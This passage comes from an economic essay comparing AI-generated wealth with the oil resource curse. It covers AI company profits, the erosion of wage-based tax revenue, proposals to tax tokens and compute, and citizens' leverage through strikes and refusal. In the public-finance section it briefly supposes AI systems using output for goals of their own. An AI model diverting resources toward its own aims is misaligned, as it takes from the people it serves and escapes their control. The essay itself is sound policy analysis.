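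Even oil production needs some workers. Iran's oil workers were a tiny part of the workforce, but they helped bring down the shah in 1978 and 1979 by stopping production. Robots might eventually maintain data centers without human workers, and AI might replace many of the officials and soldiers whom oil-funded rulers have had to keep loyal.

Andersen and colleagues found that governments tended to become more democratic after oil production peaked. AI has no geological peak, so citizens can't expect the same relief. But an individual AI owner can lose its income much faster than the owner of an oil field, because it would soon have little to sell if it stopped investing in new models. According to Lorica, models that Anthropic released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue.

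Oil states are also surrounded by economies that still need human labor. Oil customers earn their money mostly by working, and a Venezuelan whose government does not need them can look for a job in Colombia or Spain. If AI did nearly all the work everywhere, no country would be short of workers, so citizens would gain no leverage by threatening to emigrate. Countries also could not all live on exports, because the world as a whole has no foreign customers. Revenue would have to come from owners of AI, land and energy buying from one another, or from people spending what those owners and their governments gave them.

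### Who could end up with the gains

Comparisons with oil often fail to distinguish between several outcomes that would give power to different people. *Position* predicts that states will get most of their revenue by taxing AI capital, while *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* warns about AI in the hands of a few. If competition were strong enough, neither governments nor companies would capture much economic rent.

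Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff $100 million a year, and AI can do the same work for $20 million, including chips, electricity, research and a normal return for investors. An AI company with no competitors could charge the insurer $95 million and keep $75 million as rent. A government might take $60 million of that through taxes or part ownership. If many companies sold equally good AI, the price would fall to about $20 million, and competition would lead insurers to pass most of the $80 million in savings on to policyholders.

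| Change in yearly income, $ million | AI company | State | Insurer and its customers | Former claims staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company keeps the rent | +75 | 0 | +5 | −100 |
| The state captures most of the rent | +15 | +60 | +5 | −100 |
| Competition removes the rent | 0 | 0 | +80 | −100 |

The claims staff lose their wages, and the leverage that came with their work, whoever gets the $80 million.

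If a few companies keep the rent, they gain leverage over customers who can't operate without them and over governments that want their taxes and services. Very few people may control this leverage. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will still largely run the company, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders get a claim on the profits but little say. Anthropic also has a legal duty to consider people its conduct affects, but it gives them no votes.

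Oil's history is a poor guide to what would happen if foreign companies kept most of the wealth from AI. Before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the rent, oil doesn't seem to have made governments less democratic. But those companies needed the host government's permission to drill, and they couldn't offer to do the work of its ministries.

If the state captures the rent, its rulers gain leverage over companies and citizens. This outcome most resembles Kuwait or Equatorial Guinea, so the oil evidence applies to it most directly. Voters in a democracy could decide how to spend the money, as Norwegians do, as long as they could still remove the government. But AI rent may be harder to capture than oil rent. Governments took over oil fields that could not move and would keep producing for decades. A government that seized an AI company would get computers that age and models that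 customers soon abandon, and the researchers could leave. Losing them would matter less if AI took over the research.

Competition would leave no large rent to fund a government, so the government would have to keep collecting money from many businesses and households. But lower prices for services such as insurance would give customers nothing to withhold from the government. People may also lose their jobs sooner under competition, because an insurer that kept its claims staff would have to charge more than its rivals. Leverage would move to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as chips, land and electricity, and to any workers whom AI still couldn't replace.

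### Where the money goes today

At the end of 2026, the largest visible profits are in chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, compared with 71 cents of rent per dollar in the earlier example of a $70 barrel of oil. Not all of Nvidia's profit is rent, because some of it is a reward for risks the company took years ago, but strong competitors would probably have forced prices down.

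The companies that develop AI models keep much less of their revenue. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Before stock-based pay and charitable charges, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% the quarter before. Sacra, a market research firm, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue.

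That spending includes training new models as well as running existing ones. A developer that stops training soon loses its customers, so training is a cost of staying in business, and the money that pays for it isn't rent. Leaving it out would make Anthropic look more like an oil company with cheap wells.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is further from living on rent. For now, its investors are subsidizing its customers and suppliers. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the company's latest quarter. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies OpenAI took in about $10 billion and spent more than $23 billion.

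Prices are falling too. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, only about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. Lorica thinks prices will keep falling as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get better.

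Customers don't automatically buy a company's newest model. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November, accounted for 5.9% of what customers spent on running models through their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage, according to Huxiu. Some customers may have stayed with an older OpenAI model, so this is weak evidence that customers switch easily between companies.

Even so, few companies can afford to compete. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) finds that, of seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, Anthropic can't cancel 70% by value. Marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and Amazon and Microsoft also supply it with computing capacity. A price war between model developers can therefore leave a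 few larger companies with secure income from all the developers.

So far, AI chips earn high profits while model developers compete with one another, and AI provides too little money to replace ordinary taxes in a large country. If the US government had taken all of Nvidia's profit at that quarter's rate, it would have received about $260 billion a year, roughly 5% of its total revenue.

Model developers may not stay this unprofitable. Much of Anthropic's recent loss came from expensive short-term computing, which it expects to replace with long-term contracts. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If one company got far enough ahead by doing this, it could charge close to what human workers cost, like the monopolist that sells to the insurer.

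### What the oil record can predict

The oil record is most useful for judging an autocracy that captures AI rent. Its rulers would probably be harder to remove, as rulers with oil have been. It is much harder to predict whether they would also neglect their people, since Oman and Equatorial Guinea differed widely on this. For established democracies, the record is mildly reassuring about the next few years, while AI rents are small compared with tax revenue and people still do most of the work.

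Oil states can't show what happens when a government no longer needs anyone's labor, because all of them have needed some workers. The comparison with oil therefore probably overstates the danger now and understates it for a fully automated economy. The differences that make AI wealth less dangerous than oil wealth (working elections, broad tax systems and thin margins for model developers) already exist, while the most dangerous differences would appear only if AI replaced far more people than it has so far.

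Oil exporters also offer little guidance to the many countries that will mostly buy AI from abroad. If wages shrank in such a country, its government could lose much of its tax revenue without gaining any rent from AI. It would then need new sources of money, which is almost the reverse of Kuwait's position.

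## Calculating how state revenue changes when wages shrink

How much revenue a government loses when wages shrink depends on what it taxes. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*, social security contributions, which workers and employers pay mostly on wages, brought in 25.5% of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023. Personal income tax brought in 23.7%, VAT and other consumption taxes 31.3%, and corporate income tax 11.9%. Wages provided more than half of personal income tax in all 29 countries that supplied a breakdown, so taxes on employment made up between 37% and 49% of the total.

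The US federal government relies even more on workers for revenue. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office, puts federal revenue at $5,235 billion in fiscal 2025. Individual income taxes provided 51%, payroll taxes 33% and corporate taxes 9%. The combined 84% from individual income and payroll taxes overstates the role of wages, because individual income tax also covers investment income and many business profits. American states and cities rely more on sales and property taxes than the federal government does.

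So far, the AI boom hasn't made the US government more dependent on companies. Its corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, while income and payroll taxes rose, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Part of the drop is probably due to a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately. Drago and Laine's indicator of the intelligence curse is the share of revenue that comes from corporate taxes, and by that measure the United States is moving away from the curse. But the share would also fall if companies grew more powerful and used that power to pay less tax.

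Many countries outside the OECD start with a different mix of taxes. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax averaged 17.3% of tax revenue across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000.

### A richer state that needs workers less

In a hypothetical economy, output is 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. It collects 18 from wages and 8 from profits, so wages supply 69% of its revenue of 26. AI then doubles output to 200, while wages fall to 10 and profits rise to 190. At the same tax rates, the government collects 3 from wages and 38 from profits. Its revenue rises to 41, of which wages supply 7%.

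These percentages understate how much leverage workers have lost. In the first economy, most profits also depend on people working, so a long general strike would threaten nearly all of the 26 in revenue. In the second, machines would still generate most of the profits during a strike, so the government would lose little more than the 3 from wages.

The government gets richer only if output grows and it can still tax the profits. If output had stayed at 100 while wages fell to 10, revenue would have dropped to 21. And if companies in the larger economy moved more than 75 of their 190 in profits abroad, the government would collect less than the original 26, but it could still have little need of its workers.

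Governments can also tax spending. Suppose the government in both economies adds a tax that takes 20% of all consumer spending. Wage earners spend all their income after income tax, while owners spend part of theirs and invest the rest. In the second economy, the government also pays people a basic income totaling 30, and they spend all of it.

| Source of the money people spend | Spending before AI | Tax on it | Spending after AI | Tax on it |
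|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 42 | 8.4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Profits | 18 | 3.6 | 63 | 12.6 |
| Basic income | 0 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 100 | 20 |

After AI, spending from wages and the basic income appears to supply 7.4, or 37%, of the new tax. But 6 of that is money the government paid out as basic income, so taxing it has the same effect as paying a smaller basic income. If the government abolished the basic income, it would lose 6 in tax and save 30, leaving it 24 better off.

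A government that collects a lot of VAT from its citizens doesn't necessarily depend on them, because it may be funding the spending it taxes. A better measure of dependence would leave out VAT on spending that the government pays for, but still count VAT on spending from wages, savings or privately owned shares. Dividends from a public fund are harder to classify, because the answer depends on who can stop them.

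### From taxing work to taxing AI capital

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes a government should use as labor loses its economic importance. They start with the most that any government could raise by taxing wages:

maximum labor-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the labor share, and ε measures how much less people work when tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and the labor share is 60%, the government could raise at most 46% of output, by taxing wages at 77%. If the labor share is 5%, as in the second invented economy, even a 98% tax on wages would raise less than 5% of output. The maximum approaches zero as α approaches 1.

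These rates are limits rather than recommendations. Wages could also hold steady or rise in absolute terms while their share of output shrinks. If output grew twelvefold, a 5% share would equal 60% of today's output. The government would then collect as much from workers as before, but that amount would be much smaller relative to its other revenue.

As long as people consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. Unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital, a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. It also taxes existing wealth when its owners spend it. A tax that adds 25% to prices takes 20% of spending, the figure in the table, and has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Replacing all current US taxes would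 require a rate of about 37.5%. In practice, evasion limits how high the rate can go, and so does people's ability to avoid the tax by doing more for themselves at home. If the government can't raise the consumption tax far enough, some tax on capital becomes worthwhile despite the damage to investment.

Rent is an exception, because a government can tax it heavily without reducing production. But rent is hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky investment that paid off.

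Consumption taxes would stop working if little of the economy's output went to human consumption. A few owners who already had everything they wanted might reinvest nearly all their profits, or AI systems might use resources for purposes of their own. Korinek and Lockwood then recommend taxing AI capital directly. In their simplest model, an AI entity owns all the capital and uses some of its output for its own goals. The government takes a share τ of the rest, and people live on that. The entity reinvests what remains. If capital K would grow by a factor G in a year without the tax, then

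people's consumption = τGK,

next year's capital = (1 − τ)GK.

A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. The model assumes that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their consumption, and that they value next year's well-being at β times this year's. Added up over all future years, the part of well-being that depends on the tax is

ln τ ÷ (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)².

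This is greatest when τ = 1 − β, the rate at which people discount the future. With β at 0.96, the best tax rate is 4%, no matter how fast AI capital grows.

The 4% tax applies to the capital stock each year, not to profits. If 100 of capital would grow to 120, the tax is 4.8, or about a quarter of the gain. The best rate also depends on the assumption about well-being. If people are less willing to wait for future consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, it is about 11% in the same example.

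Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government wants people to live well. People in their model earn nothing and own nothing, so everything they consume comes from a tax that the government chooses to collect and pass on. The model therefore shows how much a benevolent government should take from AI, but a government in that position would have no financial reason to provide for people.

### A shortage of money in Europe

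Governments may have trouble paying their bills long before they can do without workers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* estimates the effect of automation on the 27 European Union countries, where taxes take about 37% of labor income but 19.6% of capital income. In its main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12% and capital income by 23%, but total wages, and the tax on them, grow by only 2.8%.

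Tax revenue rises, but more slowly than the economy. The labor share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, and the tax rate on capital income is 17.4 points lower than the rate on labor income. Revenue is therefore lower by 0.79% of value added (roughly, national output) than it would be if the labor share had not changed. If public services grow with demand, their rising cost brings the total increase in the deficit to 0.87% of value added. If the government instead keeps services at their previous level, the deficit falls by 1.54%.

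The gap between the two tax rates explains most of the difference between countries. The deficit rises by 0.41% of value added in Luxembourg, where the gap is small, and by 1.43% in Slovakia, where the gap is the largest in the EU.

Who owns the capital matters even more. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds and pay tax only in their home countries, the EU deficit rises by 2.9% of value added, whether or not public services grow. If governments tax that capital where companies use it, the deficit rises by only 0.8% if public services grow and 0.2% if they stay fixed. For countries that buy most of their AI from abroad, the right to tax foreign companies' local profits may be worth more than any new tax on AI.

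These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they may be too optimistic because everyone in the model keeps a job. Layoffs would reduce taxes on wages further and increase spending on benefits. The model also lets investors add as much capital as they like at a constant cost. If the amount of capital couldn't grow, wages would fall by 9 to 10%.

In this scenario, governments still depend heavily on their workers. Labor taxes' share of the revenue from the model's three taxes, on labor, capital and consumption, falls only from about 43% to about 40%. A government that has a growing deficit and still needs wage taxes may have more reason to bargain with taxpayers, much as the provincial government in Kananga turned to them after it lost its diamonds. Citizens' leverage as taxpayers could therefore increase for a while before automation goes far enough to remove it.

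### Taxes on tokens, computing power and robots

Some proposals would tax AI more directly. *Position* argues for a tax on tokens, the fragments of text a language model reads and writes. At a 10% rate, a customer's $1 bill for tokens would carry a 10-cent tax. The company that runs the computers would check the token count, because an AI developer could misreport it. If an outside check failed, the tax would be based on typical use, with an inspection of the model's inner workings as a last resort. Rates would vary by model family, because models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

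The tax's main advantage is that it goes to the country where people use the AI. Companies can already avoid tax by moving software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries, but that doesn't change where their customers are. A country that imports all its AI could still collect the tax, although anyone who ran a model on their own computers might escape it, which *Position* treats as an unsolved problem.

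Both *Position* and Korinek and Lockwood would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, to avoid making production more expensive. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would therefore pay no token tax. This undercuts the argument in *Position* that taxing automated labor like human labor would stop the tax system from favoring machines. The remaining tax closely resembles VAT on a chatbot subscription, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest collecting it through existing VAT or sales taxes.

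A token tax wouldn't replace wage taxes at today's level of AI sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue pace, a 10% tax on all its sales, including those to businesses and foreign customers, would raise about $6.8 billion a year, or 0.1% of US federal revenue in fiscal 2025.

A compute tax charges companies for owning or using AI hardware, and a robot tax charges them for their robots. Korinek and Lockwood class both as taxes on capital. They favor mostly avoiding these taxes while consumption taxes still work, because companies would respond by investing less. If AI systems came to absorb much of the economy's output, the same taxes could become important, since the wealth would be in chips and robots. A tax on robot services that people buy for themselves, such as cleaning, is a consumption tax and could start much earlier.

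### A state that depends on a few companies

Corporate and token taxes would both draw revenue from fewer taxpayers than wage taxes do. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, a government listens to taxpayers who can move income where it can't be taxed. In the second invented economy, companies earn 190 and pay 20% of it in tax. If they can move 150 of that abroad, they can cost the government 30, while workers can cost it about 3 by refusing to work.

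Ireland is the best-known example of a rich democracy in a similar position. In *More concentration, more risk*, Cronin (2026) estimates for Ireland's budget watchdog that three corporate groups paid 46% of the country's corporation tax in 2024, or roughly €13 billion. The Irish Times names them in *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). Their share has probably mattered more since then. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s corporate tax cake gets bigger* (2026), by September 2026 Ireland's finance department expected corporation tax to far exceed the €35.3 billion forecast for the year, and the tax was close to overtaking income tax as the largest source of revenue.

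The Irish government has gone to great lengths to keep these companies. In 2016 the European Commission ordered it to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The government fought the order in court for eight years and lost in 2024. Few governments would do the same for ordinary taxpayers. Fear of losing Apple may not have been the only motive, since the government also wanted to defend its right to set its own tax policy.

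Ireland depends only partly on the three groups, whose €13 billion was about 11% of all tax and social insurance revenue in 2024. Income tax, VAT and social insurance together brought in about 65%. Irish governments also have to win elections. Ireland therefore shows that large companies can get the corporate tax policies they want, but it doesn't show that a government funded mainly by a few companies would neglect its people.

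The companies also bring in revenue through their workers. *More than corporation tax* (Cronin, 2026) shows that foreign-owned multinationals in manufacturing, technology and finance accounted for 28% of Irish tax and social insurance receipts in 2024, up from 16% in 2017. More than €13 billion of that came from payroll taxes and VAT. The ten largest payers of corporation tax employ about 39,000 people, who earn more than three times the national average.

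This employment gives companies and citizens some of the same interests. Large employers in Ireland complain about poor infrastructure, and the country is short of housing, water, energy and transport. A company whose staff can't find homes has reason to press the government to build some. An AI company with hardly any staff would still want electricity and water but would have little reason to care about housing.

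Companies differ in how easily they can leave. Cronin notes that multinationals could not easily move their Irish factories, though they could gradually reduce their operations. They can move profits more easily because where profits are booked depends partly on which subsidiary owns a patent or software. Changes in US tax and trade policy could greatly affect where the largest taxpayers book their profits. Irish revenue therefore depends on US government and company decisions that Irish voters don't control.

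An AI company can't move its existing data centers, but it may be able to move the profits from its models. A country that hosts data centers could therefore end up with heavy electricity demand, some property tax revenue and few jobs, while the profits go elsewhere.

If companies can't leave, the government can tax them much more heavily, as Norway does with its 78% tax on oil profits. In the invented economy, if companies could move only 20 of their 190 in profits, they could cost the government 4 in tax. That weakens the companies' leverage over the government, but it doesn't strengthen the workers', who can still withhold only about 3 in tax. Where voters can remove the government, they could use this ability to tax companies more heavily to fund public services. An autocrat with the same companies would have the secure income of an oil state, without having to please either the companies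 or the public.

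## Judging what citizens can still withhold: work, purchases and obedience

Citizens whose taxes no longer matter may still be able to close a port, boycott a shop or refuse an order. How much this hurts a government or company depends on how well it could manage without their work, purchases or obedience.

### Why some strikes hurt more than others

A strike does most damage when nobody else can do the work, a lot of other activity depends on it, and there are few stocks to fall back on. For a strike that outlasts the stocks, a rough estimate is

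damage = (d − s) × v × (1 − r),

where d is the length of the strike in days, s is how many days the stocks last, v is the value of the activity that depends on the strikers each day, and r is the share of it that replacements, human or machine, can keep going.

Suppose dockworkers strike for 30 days. Business worth $100 million a day depends on them, importers have 10 days of stock, and managers can keep 10% of the cargo moving. The strike does damage for the 20 days after stocks run out, which comes to 20 × $100 million × 0.9, or $1.8 billion. If machines could keep 80% of the cargo moving, the damage would be $400 million. With 25 days of stock but no machines, it would be $450 million. With both, it would be $100 million.

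Britain's coal miners were as hard to replace underground in 1984 as they had been in 1974, but larger coal stocks weakened their leverage. Their strike in 1974 led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election, which he lost. By 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government had stockpiled coal at power stations, and during the strike that began that year the stations also burned far more oil. The power supply held, and the miners went back after a year without an agreement.

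Printers had strong leverage as long as publishers needed them, because nobody can stockpile a daily newspaper. In January 1986 about 6,000 printers and other staff went on strike at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers. Murdoch dismissed them and moved production to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists typed their articles straight into computers and members of another union ran the presses. The papers kept coming out, and the strikers gave up after about a year.

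Automation mainly raises r, the share of the work that can go on without the strikers. It can also raise v for the workers who remain. When machines do most of the work at a port, each technician who keeps them running can stop more trade, but this does nothing for the dockworkers who have lost their jobs.

### Coal, oil and computing

The best-known argument that workers' position in the economy helped bring about democracy is Mitchell's (2009) in *Carbon democracy*. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries moved huge amounts of energy from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals, so miners, railway workers and dockworkers could cut off the supply. After a wave of coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and backed labor reforms. Mitchell argues that the threat to energy supplies helped push industrialists and their political allies into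 accepting welfare programs and universal suffrage.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, because underground pressure brings it to the surface. Its workers were above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines and tankers replaced many of the workers who had loaded and shoveled coal, and a tanker could change its destination at sea if a strike closed one source of supply. Mitchell compares coal's route to a tree with a single trunk, and oil's to an electrical grid, where the flow can go around a blockage. After the Second World War, American planners helped switch Western Europe to oil, partly to weaken its coal miners.

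Oil workers could still find weak points. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations, and held it for two weeks. Waiting out the strike would have been far more expensive than breaking it. The company surrounded the strikers with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. When they set out to march the 250 kilometers to Baghdad, the police trapped them on the way, and their leaders went to prison.

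Mitchell is persuasive about why coal strikes frightened governments, but less so about how far those strikes explain democracy. Miners were also unusually militant because they worked in small teams with little supervision and wanted to keep it that way. Their strong position didn't guarantee success. Britain's General Strike of 1926, which began in support of the miners, collapsed after nine days.

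In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each major anti-government protest movement from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow when industrial workers dominated the movement. The evidence was weaker for movements dominated by the urban middle classes, and movements led by peasants rarely brought democratic reforms.

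Dahlum and colleagues attribute industrial workers' success to their unions, international networks and political parties, as well as their desire for democracy. So the results don't show how much of that success came from stopping production rather than from being well organized. If organization mattered most, people could in principle keep some of this power after losing their jobs. But unions recruit mainly at work, and only about 10% of American employees belong to one.

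Computing looks more like oil than coal, because a data center needs few staff, and if one stops, another hundreds of miles away can often do its work. Computing is easier to disrupt through the supply of chips, electricity and new buildings. In September 2025, after workers at the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix threatened to strike, the company agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses. These workers gained leverage because of AI, and will keep it as long as chip factories need them and demand stays high.

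### What workers have won in disputes over automation

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike at American ports from Maine to Texas. Within three days employers had offered a pay rise of 62% over six years, and the strikers went back to work while talks about automation continued. In February 2025 members approved a contract that runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment, and lets employers add partly automated equipment only with staffing guarantees.

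The dockworkers went on strike under very favorable conditions. Their ports handled a large share of the country's trade, and replacing them would have taken months. The strike also began five weeks before a presidential election. President Biden had the legal power to seek a court order suspending it but chose not to. In December, President-elect Trump publicly sided with the union on automation, giving the dockworkers support from both parties that few groups of workers will be able to count on.

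Hollywood's writers had to strike for 148 days in 2023, partly because studios had finished films and old series to show in the meantime. Under the resulting agreement, a studio can't credit AI for a script or require a writer to use it. The agreement didn't settle whether studios may train AI on writers' past work.

Video-game performers were on strike for almost 11 months, until June 2025. They won the right to refuse consent for digital copies of their voices and movements, and to suspend consent during a strike. The second right matters more for leverage, because a company with a good copy of an actor's voice could otherwise use it to keep producing performances while the actor was on strike.

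These agreements are gains, but they cover only the employers who signed them. A shipping company can't easily avoid every port on the East Coast, but a studio without a union agreement can still make films or games. If such studios use AI to produce work that audiences like just as much, the unionized studios will lose business and have less to offer their unions.

Workers can also sell their consent to automation while it still has value. In 1960, employers on the American West Coast agreed to pay $29 million over about five years for dockworkers' pensions and guaranteed earnings, in return for freedom to introduce machines. Shipping containers later eliminated most of the jobs. Dockworkers at the time did well from the deal, but later generations could not make the same bargain.

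Workers who expect automation may lose bargaining power before it arrives. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India about how large a guaranteed income they would want in exchange for giving up their job. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job asked for less, by 2 to 4 percentage points of their salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. The effect is small, and pessimism may explain both the expectation of automation and the lower demands. People may also answer a survey differently from how they would negotiate pay. But if unions also ask for less when they expect automation, employers could benefit from talking up AI that doesn't work yet.

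### Soldiers, police and officials who refuse

In the fall of 2000, miners at Kolubara, which supplied the coal for about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike to make President Slobodan Milošević admit that he had lost an election. The government sent police to break the strike, but the police did little to stop the crowds who came to protect the miners. Chenoweth (2020) recounts in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that security forces ignored orders to shoot when protesters filled Belgrade the next day. Milošević gave up power. The strike did economic damage, and disobedience stopped the government from ending it by force.

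Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that governments become vulnerable when the people they rely on start to question whether cooperating is still in their interest. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Stephan and Chenoweth, is the most influential attempt to measure this. It compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

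Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better partly because more people join them, and partly because shooting unarmed people tends to turn others against the government. Soldiers and officials also have less to fear from changing sides if the opposition isn't trying to kill them. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success.

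That figure may exaggerate the effect of defections, since soldiers also abandon a government when they see it is about to fall. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so almost half won without any. In several of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, civilian officials may have been the ones who stopped cooperating. Contrary to what Stephan and Chenoweth expected, nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely than violent ones to cause defections.

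The comparison with violence is now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalyzed the work and found misreported results and estimates that shifted with small, reasonable changes to the models. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. Stephan and Chenoweth had acknowledged that their data leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though neither problem shows that refusing to cooperate is useless.

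Nonviolent campaigns have also been failing more often. Chenoweth found that 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% after 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab gives an even bleaker figure for mass movements that demand democracy, about 90% of which have met defeat since 2010. Governments have learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents, but Chenoweth puts most of the blame on changes in the movements themselves:

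- At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010.
- Movements rely too much on marches, which are easy to organize online, and too little on strikes and other ways of disrupting the economy.
- More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third before.

If Chenoweth is right that marches are less effective than strikes, automation threatens the most effective methods, because people without jobs can march but cannot strike. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) likewise reports that boycotts and strikes often weaken a government more than huge demonstrations do. *About Non-Cooperation*, a guide by the campaign group Free DC, cites a study of 35 cases of democratic decline between 1991 and 2021, in which noncooperation succeeded about 67% of the time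 and verbal protest 33%. This is only suggestive, because there are so few cases and people are more likely to strike when they think they can win. A clearer example is the February 2020 strike by Hong Kong's hospital workers, which led the government to close all but three of its border crossings.

Disobedience can work within hours. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers sent to parliament held back, and commanders did not carry out orders to drag members out. The members voted to overturn the decree that night. According to Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, protests then helped push parliament to impeach Yoon.

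Automation would weaken this check because fewer people would have to agree. Suppose clearing a square takes 5,000 police officers. Their commander has to worry about whether officers with friends and relatives in the crowd will obey. If 50 drone operators could clear it, the government could choose them for their loyalty and pay them very well.

A government clerk told to cancel someone's benefits or passport for political reasons can lose the file, warn the person or tell a journalist. If software does the cancelling, the government needs cooperation only from the people who write the rules and those who keep the system running. Developers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders, but a government that wanted obedience could commission systems that obey them.

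Governments can also use AI to prevent confrontations. Cebul warns that they are getting better at identifying and repressing dissidents in advance. If a crowd never gathers, soldiers have no opportunity to refuse to fire on it. Mass surveillance used to require an enormous number of people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, and many more informers, for a population of 16 million. Software that reads messages and recognizes faces needs far fewer people to run it, and none of them has to meet the people they are watching.

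This check will probably weaken gradually, because governments will still need people to repair the machines, supply parts and make decisions in unfamiliar situations. A warning sign would be a government that could detain many people, or cut off their money, with a staff small enough to handpick.

### Whether companies need people as customers

Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, as Kulveit and colleagues note, so companies as a whole have a lot to lose if they replace all their workers. People often argue that companies can't do this because nobody would be left to buy what they make, but each company decides for itself whether to automate.

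In a hypothetical economy, 100 identical companies each have a payroll of $10 million. Each can replace its staff with AI for $3 million, saving $7 million. If one company does this, its former staff spend $8 million less, spread evenly over all 100 companies, so it loses only $80,000 in sales. If all 100 do it, each loses $8 million in sales, more than it saved. No company can solve the problem alone, because rehiring its staff would add $7 million to its costs and win back only $80,000 in sales. *The AI Layoff Trap*, mentioned earlier, describes this problem.

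Henry Ford doubled his workers' pay in 1914, probably because they kept quitting. In 1913 the company had to hire more than 50,000 people to keep about 14,000 jobs filled. The popular explanation is that Ford wanted his workers to be able to afford his cars, but he sold more than 200,000 cars in 1914, so they could only have been a small part of his market. AI could remove the need to retain workers, and with it this reason to raise their pay.

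The example of the 100 companies assumes that nobody else spends the money that used to go to workers. But the savings go to the companies' owners and to AI suppliers, who can spend or invest them. Economies have run with consumer spending at a much smaller share of output than in America today. In 1944, American consumers bought only about half of what the country produced, and the government bought most of the rest for the war. In China, households have bought only around 40% of national output for many years, while investment has made up about as much.

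Rich households already do much of the spending. The research firm Moody's Analytics estimated that the top 10% of American earners, those making about $250,000 a year or more, accounted for 49% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, the highest share since its data began in 1989. If that is right, the other 90% buy only about a third of the country's output. The estimate is contested, and the government's survey of household spending puts the top tenth's share closer to a quarter, though surveys tend to miss some of what the rich spend.

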